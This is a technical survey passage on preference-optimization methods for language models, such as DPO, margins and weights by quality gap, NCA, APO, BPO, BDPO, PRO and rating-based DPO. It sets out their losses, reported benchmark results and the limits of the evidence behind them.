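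A pair can also teach a model something even if neither response is good. Shared features cancel, as in the example from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, so two explanations with the same factual error can still teach the model to be clearer if one is clearer than the other. Experiments on "delta learning" test this directly, using pairs of weak responses. The same reasoning applies to pairs of good responses. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) uses questions on which correctness no longer separates a model's answers, and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest quality scores.

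### Three uses of a gap

Let g be the gap in quality and D the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred one's. The plain DPO loss is −log σ(D), and g can enter training in three ways:

- Selection: use the loss −log σ(D) if g ≥ τ, and drop the pair otherwise.
- Weighting: L = −w(g) · log σ(D)
- Margin: L = −log σ(D − m(g))

Here τ is a threshold, and w and m are functions that usually increase with the gap. Take three pairs rated 9/7, 3/1 and 9/1, whose gaps are 2, 2 and 8. Let τ be 5, and let the weight and the margin both be g/4. The table gives the size of the push on each pair both at the start of training (D = 0) and once D has reached 2.

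| Method | 9/7 or 3/1, start | 9/7 or 3/1, D = 2 | 9/1, start | 9/1, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Selection | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weighting | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Margin | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Weighting multiplies the push on a pair by the same factor throughout training. Wang and colleagues compare this to showing the model some pairs more often. With a margin, the push differs less between the pairs at the start but lasts longer on the wide-gap pair.

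The position of the weight matters too. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, put it inside σ, giving −log σ(wD). With a weight of 2, the push is 1.00 when D is 0, the same as with ordinary weighting, but it falls to 0.04 when D is 2, which is less than in plain DPO. Their weights depend on how often the model gets a maths problem wrong, not on the gap. On 500 test problems, weighting improved results for eight of twelve combinations of model and training method, worsened them for two and left two unchanged.

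### Choosing pairs by their gap

The simplest rule is to keep the pairs with the widest gaps in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) chooses responses by how many standard deviations their reward lies from the mean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% after training on pairs whose preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and whose dispreferred response was two below. When the dispreferred response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%.

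That difference is large, but the wider gap may not have caused it. The preferred response was at the same level in both runs, so widening the gap also meant using a worse dispreferred response. An absolute score for the dispreferred response would have selected the same pairs.

Other developers select pairs by the gap in implicit reward, but they disagree about whether to favor small gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* keeps pairs whose gap is at or below a threshold. Training on 10% of the data, selected this way, beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. *Less is More* (2025) gives a pair low priority if any one of its reward sources, which include implicit reward, shows a small gap.

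The theoretical argument for small gaps is weaker than the result. DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs it has not yet learned to separate, but the method usually measures the gap with a different, already preference-trained model. The model to be trained starts with a gap of zero on every pair. The ranking also puts negative gaps first, where the measuring model scores the dispreferred response higher. Some of these pairs may be instructive and others mislabelled.

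Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two kinds of gap. In theory, a fully trained model's gap in implicit reward equals the gap in quality, so they look for pairs that still have a long way to go:

score = |gap in quality according to a reward model| − |gap in implicit reward|

The absolute values help keep mislabelled pairs from scoring highly. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model rated a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model rated the correct one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, against an average of about 1.3. Choosing the top 40% of pairs by this score beat choosing a random 40% on both models tested, by 2.5 and 6.2 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

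### Weights and margins in practice

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of weights and margins, because they used the same human judgements for both. Annotators rated the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, and these ratings were converted to a gap of 1, 2 or 3. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the model scored 91.5 when training ignored the size of the gap, 91.5 when training used the gap as a margin, and 92.7 when training used it as a weight.

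The advantage mostly disappeared in language models trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the scores were 40.4 for plain DPO, 41.1 with a margin and 41.0 with a weight, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, all three scores were between 52.6 and 52.9.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the best theoretical account of the margin. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if each response's score has random noise of a certain kind and the judge picks the response with the higher noisy score. Plain DPO raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher noisy score. With a margin of m, training raises the probability that its noisy score is higher by more than m. Amini and colleagues set m to a constant times an increasing function of the gap in quality between the two responses.

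They tested this by training GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews and comparing runs on positivity and drift from the starting model. With 5,000 pairs, every run on the frontier (those that no other run beat on both measures) used a margin. With 7,500 pairs, 66% of the frontier runs did, and with 10,000, all of them did. They found that the margin helped most when pairs were scarce.

In *Llama 2* (2023), a margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs whose responses clearly differed. A larger margin improved accuracy on these pairs further, but it also pushed rewards towards the extremes. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. Meta continued to filter out pairs with similar responses, so it still used the difference within a pair to select pairs.

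A margin can also be too large for the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair. On data with small gaps, the win rate was 3.2% with a margin of 6 and 49.5% with a margin of 1. On data with large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 32%. This is weaker evidence for matching the margin to the gap than it looks, because the 3.2% win rate may be due as much to β as to the data. SimPO multiplies the average log-probability per token by β, which was 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data, so a margin of 6 required a difference of 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

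### HalluVL-DPO

Khayatan and colleagues developed HalluVL-DPO for models that read images but describe things that aren't in them. For example, a model asked what logo is on the batter's cap may describe one even if nobody in the picture is wearing a cap. They made most of the training pairs by having the model answer questions with correct hints, which produced the better answers, and with misleading hints, which produced the worse ones.

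GPT-5 mini then compared the two answers and scored how much they differed in meaning. A score of 1 means the answers are nearly identical, 2 means they mention the same objects but differ in details, and 3 means one mentions an object the other does not. The score multiplies the whole pair's loss, as in the weighting formula above.

Before training, Khayatan and colleagues divide each score by the average for its type of question. If half the pairs of one type score 2 and the other half 3, their weights become 0.8 and 1.2. Since only about 1,500 of the 20,000 pairs scored 1, the weighting mostly gives pairs that scored 3 somewhat more weight than pairs that scored 2.

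In the results below, positive recognition is accuracy on questions about objects in the image, and adversarial recognition is accuracy on questions about plausible objects that are not in the image. CP-Bench questions are about details of an object. The object is in the image for "true presupposition" questions and absent for "counterfactual" ones. CHAIRs, used earlier, measures invented objects, so lower scores are better.

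| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unweighted | LLaVA-1.5-7B, weighted | Qwen2-VL-7B, unweighted | Qwen2-VL-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive recognition | 87.35 | 84.30 | 93.40 | 92.03 |
| Adversarial recognition | 76.50 | 81.28 | 83.25 | 84.82 |
| CP-Bench, counterfactual | 71.22 | 73.51 | 63.38 | 75.00 |
| CP-Bench, true presupposition | 75.54 | 72.43 | 75.27 | 69.59 |
| CHAIRs | 12.0 | 14.8 | 23.4 | 19.4 |

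With weights, both models got better at denying absent objects and worse at acknowledging present ones. The original LLaVA model accepted almost every premise, scoring 0.54% on the counterfactual questions and 100% on the others. Unweighted training made it say no much more often, and adding the weights increased this slightly. CP-Bench has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so the average of the two scores is a fair summary. Adding the weights lowered LLaVA's average slightly, from 73.4% to 73.0%.

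For Qwen the average rose from 69.3% to 72.3%, but that comparison isn't controlled because Khayatan and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each version. The unweighted model used batches of 64 pairs and the weighted one batches of 16, so the weighted model got about four times as many updates from the same data. The adapters, the small sets of parameters added for training, also differed in size. The 11.6-point gain on counterfactual questions could come from any of these differences. The two LLaVA runs are better evidence because they used the same settings, and they show more of a shift in the balance between "yes" and "no" answers than a general improvement.

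A further experiment suggests why. Khayatan and colleagues trained one LLaVA model on 9,000 pairs that scored 2 and another on 9,000 that scored 3. The second did much better on adversarial recognition, 88.95% against 74.82%, but much worse on positive recognition, 74.65% against 88.40%. They attribute this to pairs scoring 3 more often when the preferred answer is a denial. Dividing by the average for each type of question reduces this imbalance but can't remove it within a type, such as questions about whether an object is present.

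### Distance in meaning and difference in quality

HalluVL-DPO's score measures how different two answers are, not how much better one is. Suppose the preferred answer says a traffic light is red and the dispreferred one says it is green. They score 2 because they mention the same object and differ in a detail, although a driver who believed the wrong answer might be killed. Two accurate descriptions score 3 if the only difference is that one also mentions a cloud.

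A distance also doesn't show which answer is better. GPT-5 mini receives the two texts without the image and without being told which is preferred, so swapping them should not change the score. Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes fails to follow a hint, which can make a pair unsuitable for training. If the supposedly better answer is the one that invents an object, the pair may still get a 3, and training then favors the wrong answer most strongly. A difference in quality would be negative for such a pair, which would reveal the mistake.

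The problem is worse when the distance comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, give the example of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A near copy with the opposite opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a reworded statement of the same opinion had 0.82. They built 875 such sets of three statements. The best of four standard embedding models ranked the agreeing statement closer 48.3% of the time, and the other three did so between 6.3% and 26.7% of the time. On ordinary data, all four scored between 57% and 66%.

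These were political opinions, and a capable language model would detect the change from "legal" to "illegal". But HalluVL-DPO also uses embeddings to discard pairs whose answers are too similar before the judge scores them. This filter could discard a pair in which the dispreferred answer is a near copy of the preferred one with a single fatal error. *HSCR* (2025), a method for medical images, ranks several dispreferred responses by how similar they are to the preferred one. A report that names the wrong lung but is otherwise identical might therefore rank as the best of them.

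One remedy is to measure distance only along a direction that corresponds to quality. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) do this for safety in *LEGEND*. They subtract the embeddings of harmful answers from those of harmless answers to the same questions and average the differences, which gives a direction from harmful to harmless. For new pairs, they measure how far apart the responses are along that direction, sort the distances into a few bins and use each bin's value as the margin for its pairs. Differences in wording unrelated to safety should then have little effect on the margin, and the sign of the distance shows which response is safer. The margins raised reward models' accuracy by about 2% and the win rate for harmless responses by about 10%. However, the method needs example responses that differ clearly in the relevant quality, and Feng and colleagues note that such data is not readily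 available for most qualities other than safety.

### What a true gap still leaves out

Even a perfect measure of the gap between two responses does not show how good either one is. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), each response starts with an absolute label of good, normal or bad, and each pair is weighted by the gap between its labels: 1 for the same label, 3 for neighbouring labels and 10 for good against bad. Two good responses therefore get the same weight as two bad ones. Wang and colleagues avoided the worst cases by letting annotators mark both responses as invalid, and they excluded those judgements. They added this absolute judgement because comparing such responses would have been pointless.

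HalluVL-DPO's middle category has the same problem. Khayatan and colleagues illustrate it with a pair in which both answers describe cars that are not in the image, and the preferred one only adds slightly more relevant detail. Training on this pair favours an answer that accepts the false premise, the behaviour the method is meant to remove.

Two things limit the damage from such pairs but don't eliminate it. A pair scored 2 gets only two-thirds of the weight of a pair scored 3, and the false premise is common to both answers, so it should largely cancel and leave only the detail to be learned. But the weight is never zero, and if every pair of one type scored 2, dividing by the average would restore the full weight of 1. Such pairs also don't teach the model to say that there are no cars. Weights change how much each pair contributes but leave the objective relative, as *Does Expert Supervision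 Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes of another weighting method.

Down-weighting also affects good pairs. A pair also scores 2 if the preferred answer correctly says that the lights on a skyscraper are blue and the dispreferred one falsely says that they are red. Khayatan and colleagues deliberately made pairs like this, and removing them hurt performance on all their benchmarks. Training on 9,000 pairs that scored 2 raised LLaVA's rate of rejecting false premises from about 6% to 64%, so many pairs with this score are evidently useful. A developer who lowered their weight further to suppress the imaginary cars would lose some of that benefit.

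## The case for giving each response its own training target

The scores discussed so far rate the text of a response, either on its own or against the other response in its pair. Some researchers want absolute values in the loss for a different reason. DPO constrains only the difference between the two implicit rewards, so the loss does not fix how likely either response should become. They give each response its own target, usually to make the preferred response more likely than it is under the reference model and the dispreferred one less likely. These targets concern likelihood rather than quality, and they need only the label that says which response is preferred.

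### How the loss falls while both responses become less likely

Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). Suppose training takes them from zero to −1 and −4. The difference is then 3, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, as it would for a pair the model had learned well. But with β at 0.1, a reward of −1 means the model is about 22,000 times less likely to produce the preferred response than before training. Rewards of +1 and −2 would give the same loss.

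Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. The loss also does little to correct it afterwards. When the preferred response has a reward of −1 and the dispreferred response has a reward of −4, the factor that scales the pair's update is only 0.05, so the update barely raises the preferred response's likelihood.

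Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version. Starting from a model that minimises the DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all the responses in the data for some prompt by a common factor and distribute the freed probability among other responses in any way. The new model also minimises the loss.

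When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the probability of other responses must rise. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to responses A, B and C, and the data contain a single judgement, that B is better than A. If training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the model has learned the preference, but C has risen to 0.7 even though nobody has judged it.

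In practice, DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model, even as the model separates the two responses better.

### Why the dispreferred response can dominate

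The two log-probabilities enter the DPO loss with equal and opposite weight, so it isn't obvious why both should fall instead of both rising. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute this to the slope of log p, which is 1/p, so a given change in probability changes log p more when p is small.

In their example, the preferred response has probability 0.4 and the dispreferred one has probability 0.1. Lowering the dispreferred response's probability by 0.09, to 0.01, widens the log-ratio between the two by 2.3, while raising the preferred response's probability by the same amount, to 0.49, widens it by only 0.2. Even raising the preferred response's probability to 1 would widen the log-ratio by only 0.92, but lowering the dispreferred response's probability toward zero widens it without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum wherever the preferred response's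 probability settles.

This explains toy models better than real ones, since a long response might have a log-probability of −120, which leaves plenty of room to rise. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that making a response more likely is also harder than making it less likely. A model can make a particular response less likely by favouring a different token at any one step, but to make it more likely, the model has to favour the right token at each step.

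Updates from different pairs also interfere with each other. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. These explanations are all compatible.

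Cho and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses in a real model, Qwen 0.5B, trained with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Both probabilities fell, but the dispreferred response's fell faster. Developers would rarely repeat the data so many times, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Whether the fall does any harm

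DPO can improve a model's output while making the preferred responses less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically fallen by about 10. One such drop can outweigh small gains on all the other tokens. If 200 tokens each gain 0.02 and one loses 10, the whole response becomes about 400 times less likely. Im and colleagues think this is why the output can improve even when the likelihood of preferred responses falls.

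Their experiments also count against the simplest remedy, which is to act directly to keep the preferred response's probability from falling. They compared DPO with two methods that do this. One adds supervised training on the preferred response, and the other, DPOP, adds a penalty whenever that response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Both had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all three models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 21.7% for DPO, 15.9% for DPOP and 4.1% for DPO with supervised training.

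Im and colleagues' own method scored 25.0%. It divides log-probabilities by length and penalises any change, up or down, in the pair's total probability:

penalty = λ · (log[(π̄_θ(y⁺ | x) + π̄_θ(y⁻ | x)) / (π̄_ref(y⁺ | x) + π̄_ref(y⁻ | x))])²

Here π̄ is the length-normalised probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty fixes the total probability of the pair, and DPO determines how it is split between the two responses. At least for chat, preventing probability from shifting to unseen responses seems to help more than only raising the probability of the preferred response.

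### Separate terms: NCA and APO-zero

Chen and colleagues call their method noise contrastive alignment (NCA). It trains the model to tell, from a single response, whether the text came from an ideal model or from the reference model. For an ordinary preference pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁻)

Only the first two terms contain r⁺. Their slope is

−(1 − σ(r⁺)) + ½σ(r⁺) = (3/2)σ(r⁺) − 1

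which is zero when σ(r⁺) = 2/3, or r⁺ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Below this value, training makes the preferred response likelier, and above it, training makes the response less likely. With β at 0.1, the target is to make the preferred response 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference model.

The pairwise form of NCA sets a target for the preferred response but not for the dispreferred one. The only term that contains r⁻ has a slope of ½σ(r⁻), which is positive everywhere, so lowering r⁻ always lowers the loss. The downward push shrinks from 0.25 at the start to 0.009 when r⁻ is −4, but never reaches zero.

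NCA rules out the outcome described earlier. Its loss starts at 1.39, rises to 1.48 when the preferred response has a reward of −1 and the dispreferred one −4, and falls to 1.03 when the rewards are +1 and −2. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained two models on pairs of worked solutions and averaged their scores over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 35.7 with NCA and 25.5 with DPO, though two sets of school maths problems account for nearly three quarters of that difference. Mixtral-8×7B started at 56.3 and scored 57.9 with NCA and 50.1 with DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that likelihood matters more in mathematics because the preferred response is often the correct solution, not just the better of two attempts.

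Anchored preference optimization comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Its main variant, APO-zero, has the loss

L = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-zero pushes r⁺ up and r⁻ down, with no finite target for either. The size of each push is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest at r = 0 and shrinks in both directions, so the push on a preferred response weakens if its reward has already fallen a long way. APO-zero does not prevent both rewards from falling, either. Its loss still improves from 0 at the start to −0.25 when r⁺ = −1 and r⁻ = −4. But the loss is −0.61 when r⁺ = +1 and r⁻ = −2, so APO-zero, unlike DPO, distinguishes between the two outcomes.

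D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested APO-zero on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs in which the preferred response was GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's own answer. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, the best APO-zero checkpoint improved by 7.65 points and the best DPO checkpoint by 0.55.

### Limits on the dispreferred response: BPO and BDPO

Sun and colleagues' balanced preference optimization (BPO) keeps the two responses in step by training on whichever is lagging:

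L = −log σ(min(r⁺, −α·r⁻))

where α is between 0 and 1. If r⁺ is the smaller quantity, only the preferred response gets a push, and the push is upward. Otherwise only the dispreferred response gets one, and it is downward. The loss cannot keep falling unless both rewards move in the intended direction. Neither has a finite target, but the dispreferred response cannot run far ahead.

Sun and colleagues say a smaller α eases the penalty on the dispreferred response. It does make each push on that response smaller, but the two quantities balance only when r⁻ has fallen 1/α times as far as r⁺ has risen, which is more than three times as far when α is 0.3.

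BPO's headline gain of 11.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition maths problems, is measured against the untrained model. The gain over DPO is 5.7 points, from 41.0 to 46.7. The BPO run also used a different outer loss function. With DPO's logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5, a gain of 3.5. Most of the 5.7 points come from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where the score rose from 6.7% to 30.0% (two problems to nine). The gain was larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 18.8 to 28.9.

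Cho and colleagues' bounded DPO (BDPO) limits how much the dispreferred response can contribute. In the DPO loss, it replaces that response's probability under the trained model with a mixture of the trained and reference models. In terms of implicit rewards, the loss is

L = −log σ( r⁺ − β log[λ · π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) + 1 − λ] )

where λ, here a mixing weight between 0 and 1, is usually 0.5. However unlikely the dispreferred response becomes, the expression in square brackets cannot fall below 1 − λ. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, driving that response's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the quantity inside σ, and on its own it would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. Any larger improvement has to come from the preferred response.

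The bound also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If a pair's loss never rises above its starting value, r⁺ can't fall below β log(1 − λ). With λ at 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with a single pair, so the proof doesn't rule out interference between pairs.

The downward push on the dispreferred response starts out half as strong as the push on the preferred response. It never quite stops, but it soon becomes negligible. Once the dispreferred response is ten times less likely than it was at the start, the downward push is about a tenth as strong as the push on the preferred response, and the method is close to imitation of the preferred response.

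BDPO's gains over DPO are modest. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, BDPO raised the score from 25.25 to 27.15 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 72.73 to 74.28 for the 7B model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model improved from 27.45% to 29.95%. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. In their IFEval test on the smaller model, DPOP and DPO with supervised training both slightly beat plain DPO, which conflicts with Im and colleagues' results on chat.

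### A finite target for both responses: PRO

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the loss. They show that DPO's loss, computed over all possible pairs, splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's reward according to how often the response wins. The second keeps the model near the reference model and uses no preference labels. In practice, developers compute both parts only on labelled pairs. On a single pair, the second part depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r⁺ − r⁻, so it no longer prevents both from falling together.

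Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), extends the restraint to responses that nobody has labelled. Listing them all is impossible, so PRO treats them as one "hyper response", H, whose probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses. For a single pair, one version of the loss reduces, apart from constants, to

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + c·[h(r⁺ − r_H) + h(r⁻ − r_H)]

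where h(z) = −log σ(z) − log σ(−z), r_H is the implicit reward of H, and c sets the strength of the restraint. The function h is smallest at zero, so the added terms pull both responses towards the implicit reward of everything else. Any particular long response has a minute probability, so H has nearly all the probability both before and after training, and r_H stays close to zero.

Both responses now have finite targets. If c is 1, the reward settles at about +0.53 for the preferred response and −0.53 for the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred response's reward falls below −0.53 while the preferred response's is at its target, training pushes the dispreferred reward back up.

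Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β and reported the best results for each method. PRO beat DPO by 20.2% to 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, by 6.06 to 5.52 on MT-Bench and by 29.0 to 19.2 on IFEval. DPO was slightly ahead on the raw AlpacaEval win rate and on ARC, a set of science questions. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on conversations, DPO's answers became much longer as training continued and its win rate dropped, while PRO's answer length and win rate stayed roughly steady.

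The restraint matters most when the data consist mainly of undesired responses. PRO can also use unpaired responses labelled desired or undesired, which let Guo and colleagues discard 99% of the desired ones. With a weak restraint, the model repeated meaningless tokens and won 5.6% of comparisons. It won 57.2% when the restraint was seven times as strong.

### DPO and the five alternatives at the same point

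The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the earlier rewards of −1 and −4. A positive number means that training makes the response more likely. The settings are β = 0.1, α = 0.5 for BPO, λ = 0.5 for BDPO and c = 1 for PRO. Because the losses have different scales, the signs and relative sizes within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

| Loss | Push on preferred | Push on dispreferred | Target for r⁺ | Target for r⁻ |
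|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | none | none |
| NCA | +0.60 | −0.01 | 0.69 | none |
| APO-zero | +0.20 | −0.02 | none | none |
| BPO | +0.73 | 0 | none | none |
| BDPO | +0.72 | about 0 | none | none |
| PRO | +0.51 | +0.92 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

Once the preferred response's probability has fallen, all five alternatives push it up much more strongly than DPO does. Only PRO also raises the dispreferred response's probability.

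### An outside test in speech

The results above come from the methods' developers. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* compares DPO, APO-zero and NCA on text-to-speech models. The preferred response is a human recording or the output of a stronger speech model, and the dispreferred one is the starting model's output. The table covers CosyVoice, one of the two models tested. It shows the percentage of words that a speech recognition program got wrong, with the change in the preferred speech's log-likelihood per token in brackets. The error rate before training was 3.87%.

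| Preferred speech | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings, β = 0.1 | 4.59 (−0.35) | 3.73 (+0.08) | 3.76 (+0.03) |
| Human recordings, β = 0.01 | 29.78 (−3.47) | 3.77 (+0.06) | 3.67 (+0.06) |
| Stronger speech model, β = 0.1 | 3.27 (−0.32) | 3.32 (+0.15) | 3.62 (+0.04) |

APO-zero and NCA made the preferred speech more likely in every case, as intended. They also still worked at a low β at which DPO failed. But when the preferred speech came from the stronger model, DPO had the lowest error rate even though it had made that speech less likely. With the other model, GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made human recordings more likely while the error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Separate targets therefore seem to make training more stable, but a more likely preferred response does not reliably mean better output.

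The experiment also shows how far the likelihood of a dispreferred response can fall without a floor. At the lower β, NCA reduced the log-likelihood of the starting model's outputs by about 7 per token, but it still had the lowest error rate of the three.

### A likelihood target is not a quality score

None of the pairwise losses uses any information about how good each response is. In the 9/7 and 9/1 pairs from earlier, the 7 might be a correct but wordy answer about a medicine, and the 1 might recommend a dangerous dose. Both answers start with an implicit reward of zero, so NCA applies a downward push of 0.25 to each. The other losses, including DPO, also treat the two alike at the start. Later the pushes can differ, but only because the likelihoods have moved by different amounts. NCA and APO-zero would keep pushing the wordy answer down for as long as training lasts. PRO would stop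 at a fixed level, but that level would be the same for the wordy answer and the dangerous one.

The preferred response raises a similar difficulty. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset whose preferred responses usually merit 8 out of 10 and whose dispreferred ones merit 6. A model that already produces answers worth 9 may get worse if training makes the 8s likelier. For such cases they propose APO-down, which lowers both responses but lowers the dispreferred one further:

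L = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

They tested both variants on the GPT-4 Turbo revisions and on UltraFeedback pairs, where about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. The table gives the average change in MixEval-Hard score over 18 checkpoints.

| Source of preferred responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions by a stronger model | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
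| Mostly weaker models | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |

Whether it was better to raise or lower the probability of the preferred response depended on the source of the data, and the ranking of the three methods for each dataset was the same on a later version of the test. Separate targets may therefore still require quality scores, because choosing between the two targets requires knowing how good the preferred response is compared with the model's usual output, and the preference label does not contain that information. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a reward model could make the choice for each pair.

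Chen and colleagues' version of NCA for explicit rewards puts ratings into the targets themselves. Each of the K responses to a prompt has a share, w, of the total, calculated from the ratings as described earlier. The loss is

L = −Σ [ w · log σ(r) + (1/K) · log σ(−r) ]

summed over the responses. Setting the slope to zero, as before, gives a target of r = log(K·w) for each response. A response whose share is above average gets an upward push at the start, and one whose share is below average gets a downward push.

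With unscaled ratings, the targets are +0.57 and −1.43 for the 9/7 pair and +0.69 and −7.31 for the 9/1 pair. The dangerous answer has a much lower target than the wordy one, and both targets are finite. With more than two responses, a good runner-up can have a positive target, which pushes it upward. For example, four responses rated 9, 8, 3 and 1 have targets of about +1.07, +0.07, −4.93 and −6.93.

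On UltraFeedback, human judges preferred this version of NCA to standard DPO in 59.4% of comparisons. But NCA used all four responses to each prompt, while standard DPO used two. When Chen and colleagues gave DPO three pairs per prompt, matching the best response with each of the others, it won 58.1% of comparisons with standard DPO. Most of NCA's advantage may therefore come from the additional responses, not the ratings.

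The shares still ignore the overall level of the ratings, so the best of four harmful answers would get an upward push.

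## The case for scoring both responses

A developer who scores both responses in a pair knows how good each one is as well as how far apart they are. The main argument for scoring both is that the same preference label can apply to three situations that seem to call for different training. Viano and colleagues argue that a model should imitate both responses if both are good and forget both if both are poor. They consider DPO's approach of favouring one response over the other justified only when one is good and the other is poor. An algorithm that receives only the preference label cannot treat these cases differently.

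The same ambiguity makes it hard to interpret a fall in likelihood. Making a preferred response less likely, as DPO can do, is probably a loss if the response was rated 9 but may be an improvement if it was rated 3. Viano and colleagues therefore doubt that training should always keep the preferred response's likelihood from falling, which is what NCA is meant to do.

The argument is stronger for pairs of good responses than for pairs of poor ones. A response scored 7 is usually worth imitating, unless the model already writes better answers. But training the model to forget two poor answers doesn't teach it what to write instead, and Guo and colleagues' experiment with mostly undesired responses showed that the model can end up producing meaningless text.

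### Adding ratings to DPO

Viano and colleagues call their main algorithm Rating DPO, or RDPO. It has four steps:

1. Take preference pairs in which a judge has rated both responses, and compute each pair's rating gap, g.
2. Choose β as in DPO, usually 0.1, and a second constant, β₁, which should be smaller the more the developer trusts the ratings.
3. For each pair, compute D, the difference in implicit reward.
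4. Update the model to lower the loss L = −log σ(D − (β/β₁)·g).

This is the rating-gap margin mentioned earlier. To derive it, they start from the objective behind DPO and add the rating, r̂, to the reward. The model that best balances this combined reward against drift has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β₁) / Z(x)

Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss in step 4, because Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. The trained model therefore combines a reward learned from the preference labels with the ratings.

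A second algorithm, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true gap. If the noise follows a normal distribution with variance V, the loss is

L = −log σ(D) + (g − D)²/(2V)

The label affects only the first term and the rating only the second, so a pair without ratings can still contribute to the first.

### What ratings add in theory

Preference labels carry little information about the size of large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 8 points higher wins 99.97% of comparisons, and one with a 10-point lead wins 99.995%. Telling these cases apart would take thousands of comparisons, whereas the gap between two ratings shows the difference directly.

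The guarantee for ML-RDPO reflects this. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Viano and colleagues prove that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most

√( C · min{ e^R · R², R² + V } / N )

where R is the highest possible reward, N is the number of pairs, and C is larger when the data cover the relevant responses poorly. The first expression in the curly brackets applies to learning from labels and the second to learning from ratings. If R is 8 and V is 1, the first is about 191,000 and the second is 65, so ratings give the same bound with roughly 3,000 times fewer pairs. These are worst-case bounds, and the real saving may be far smaller.

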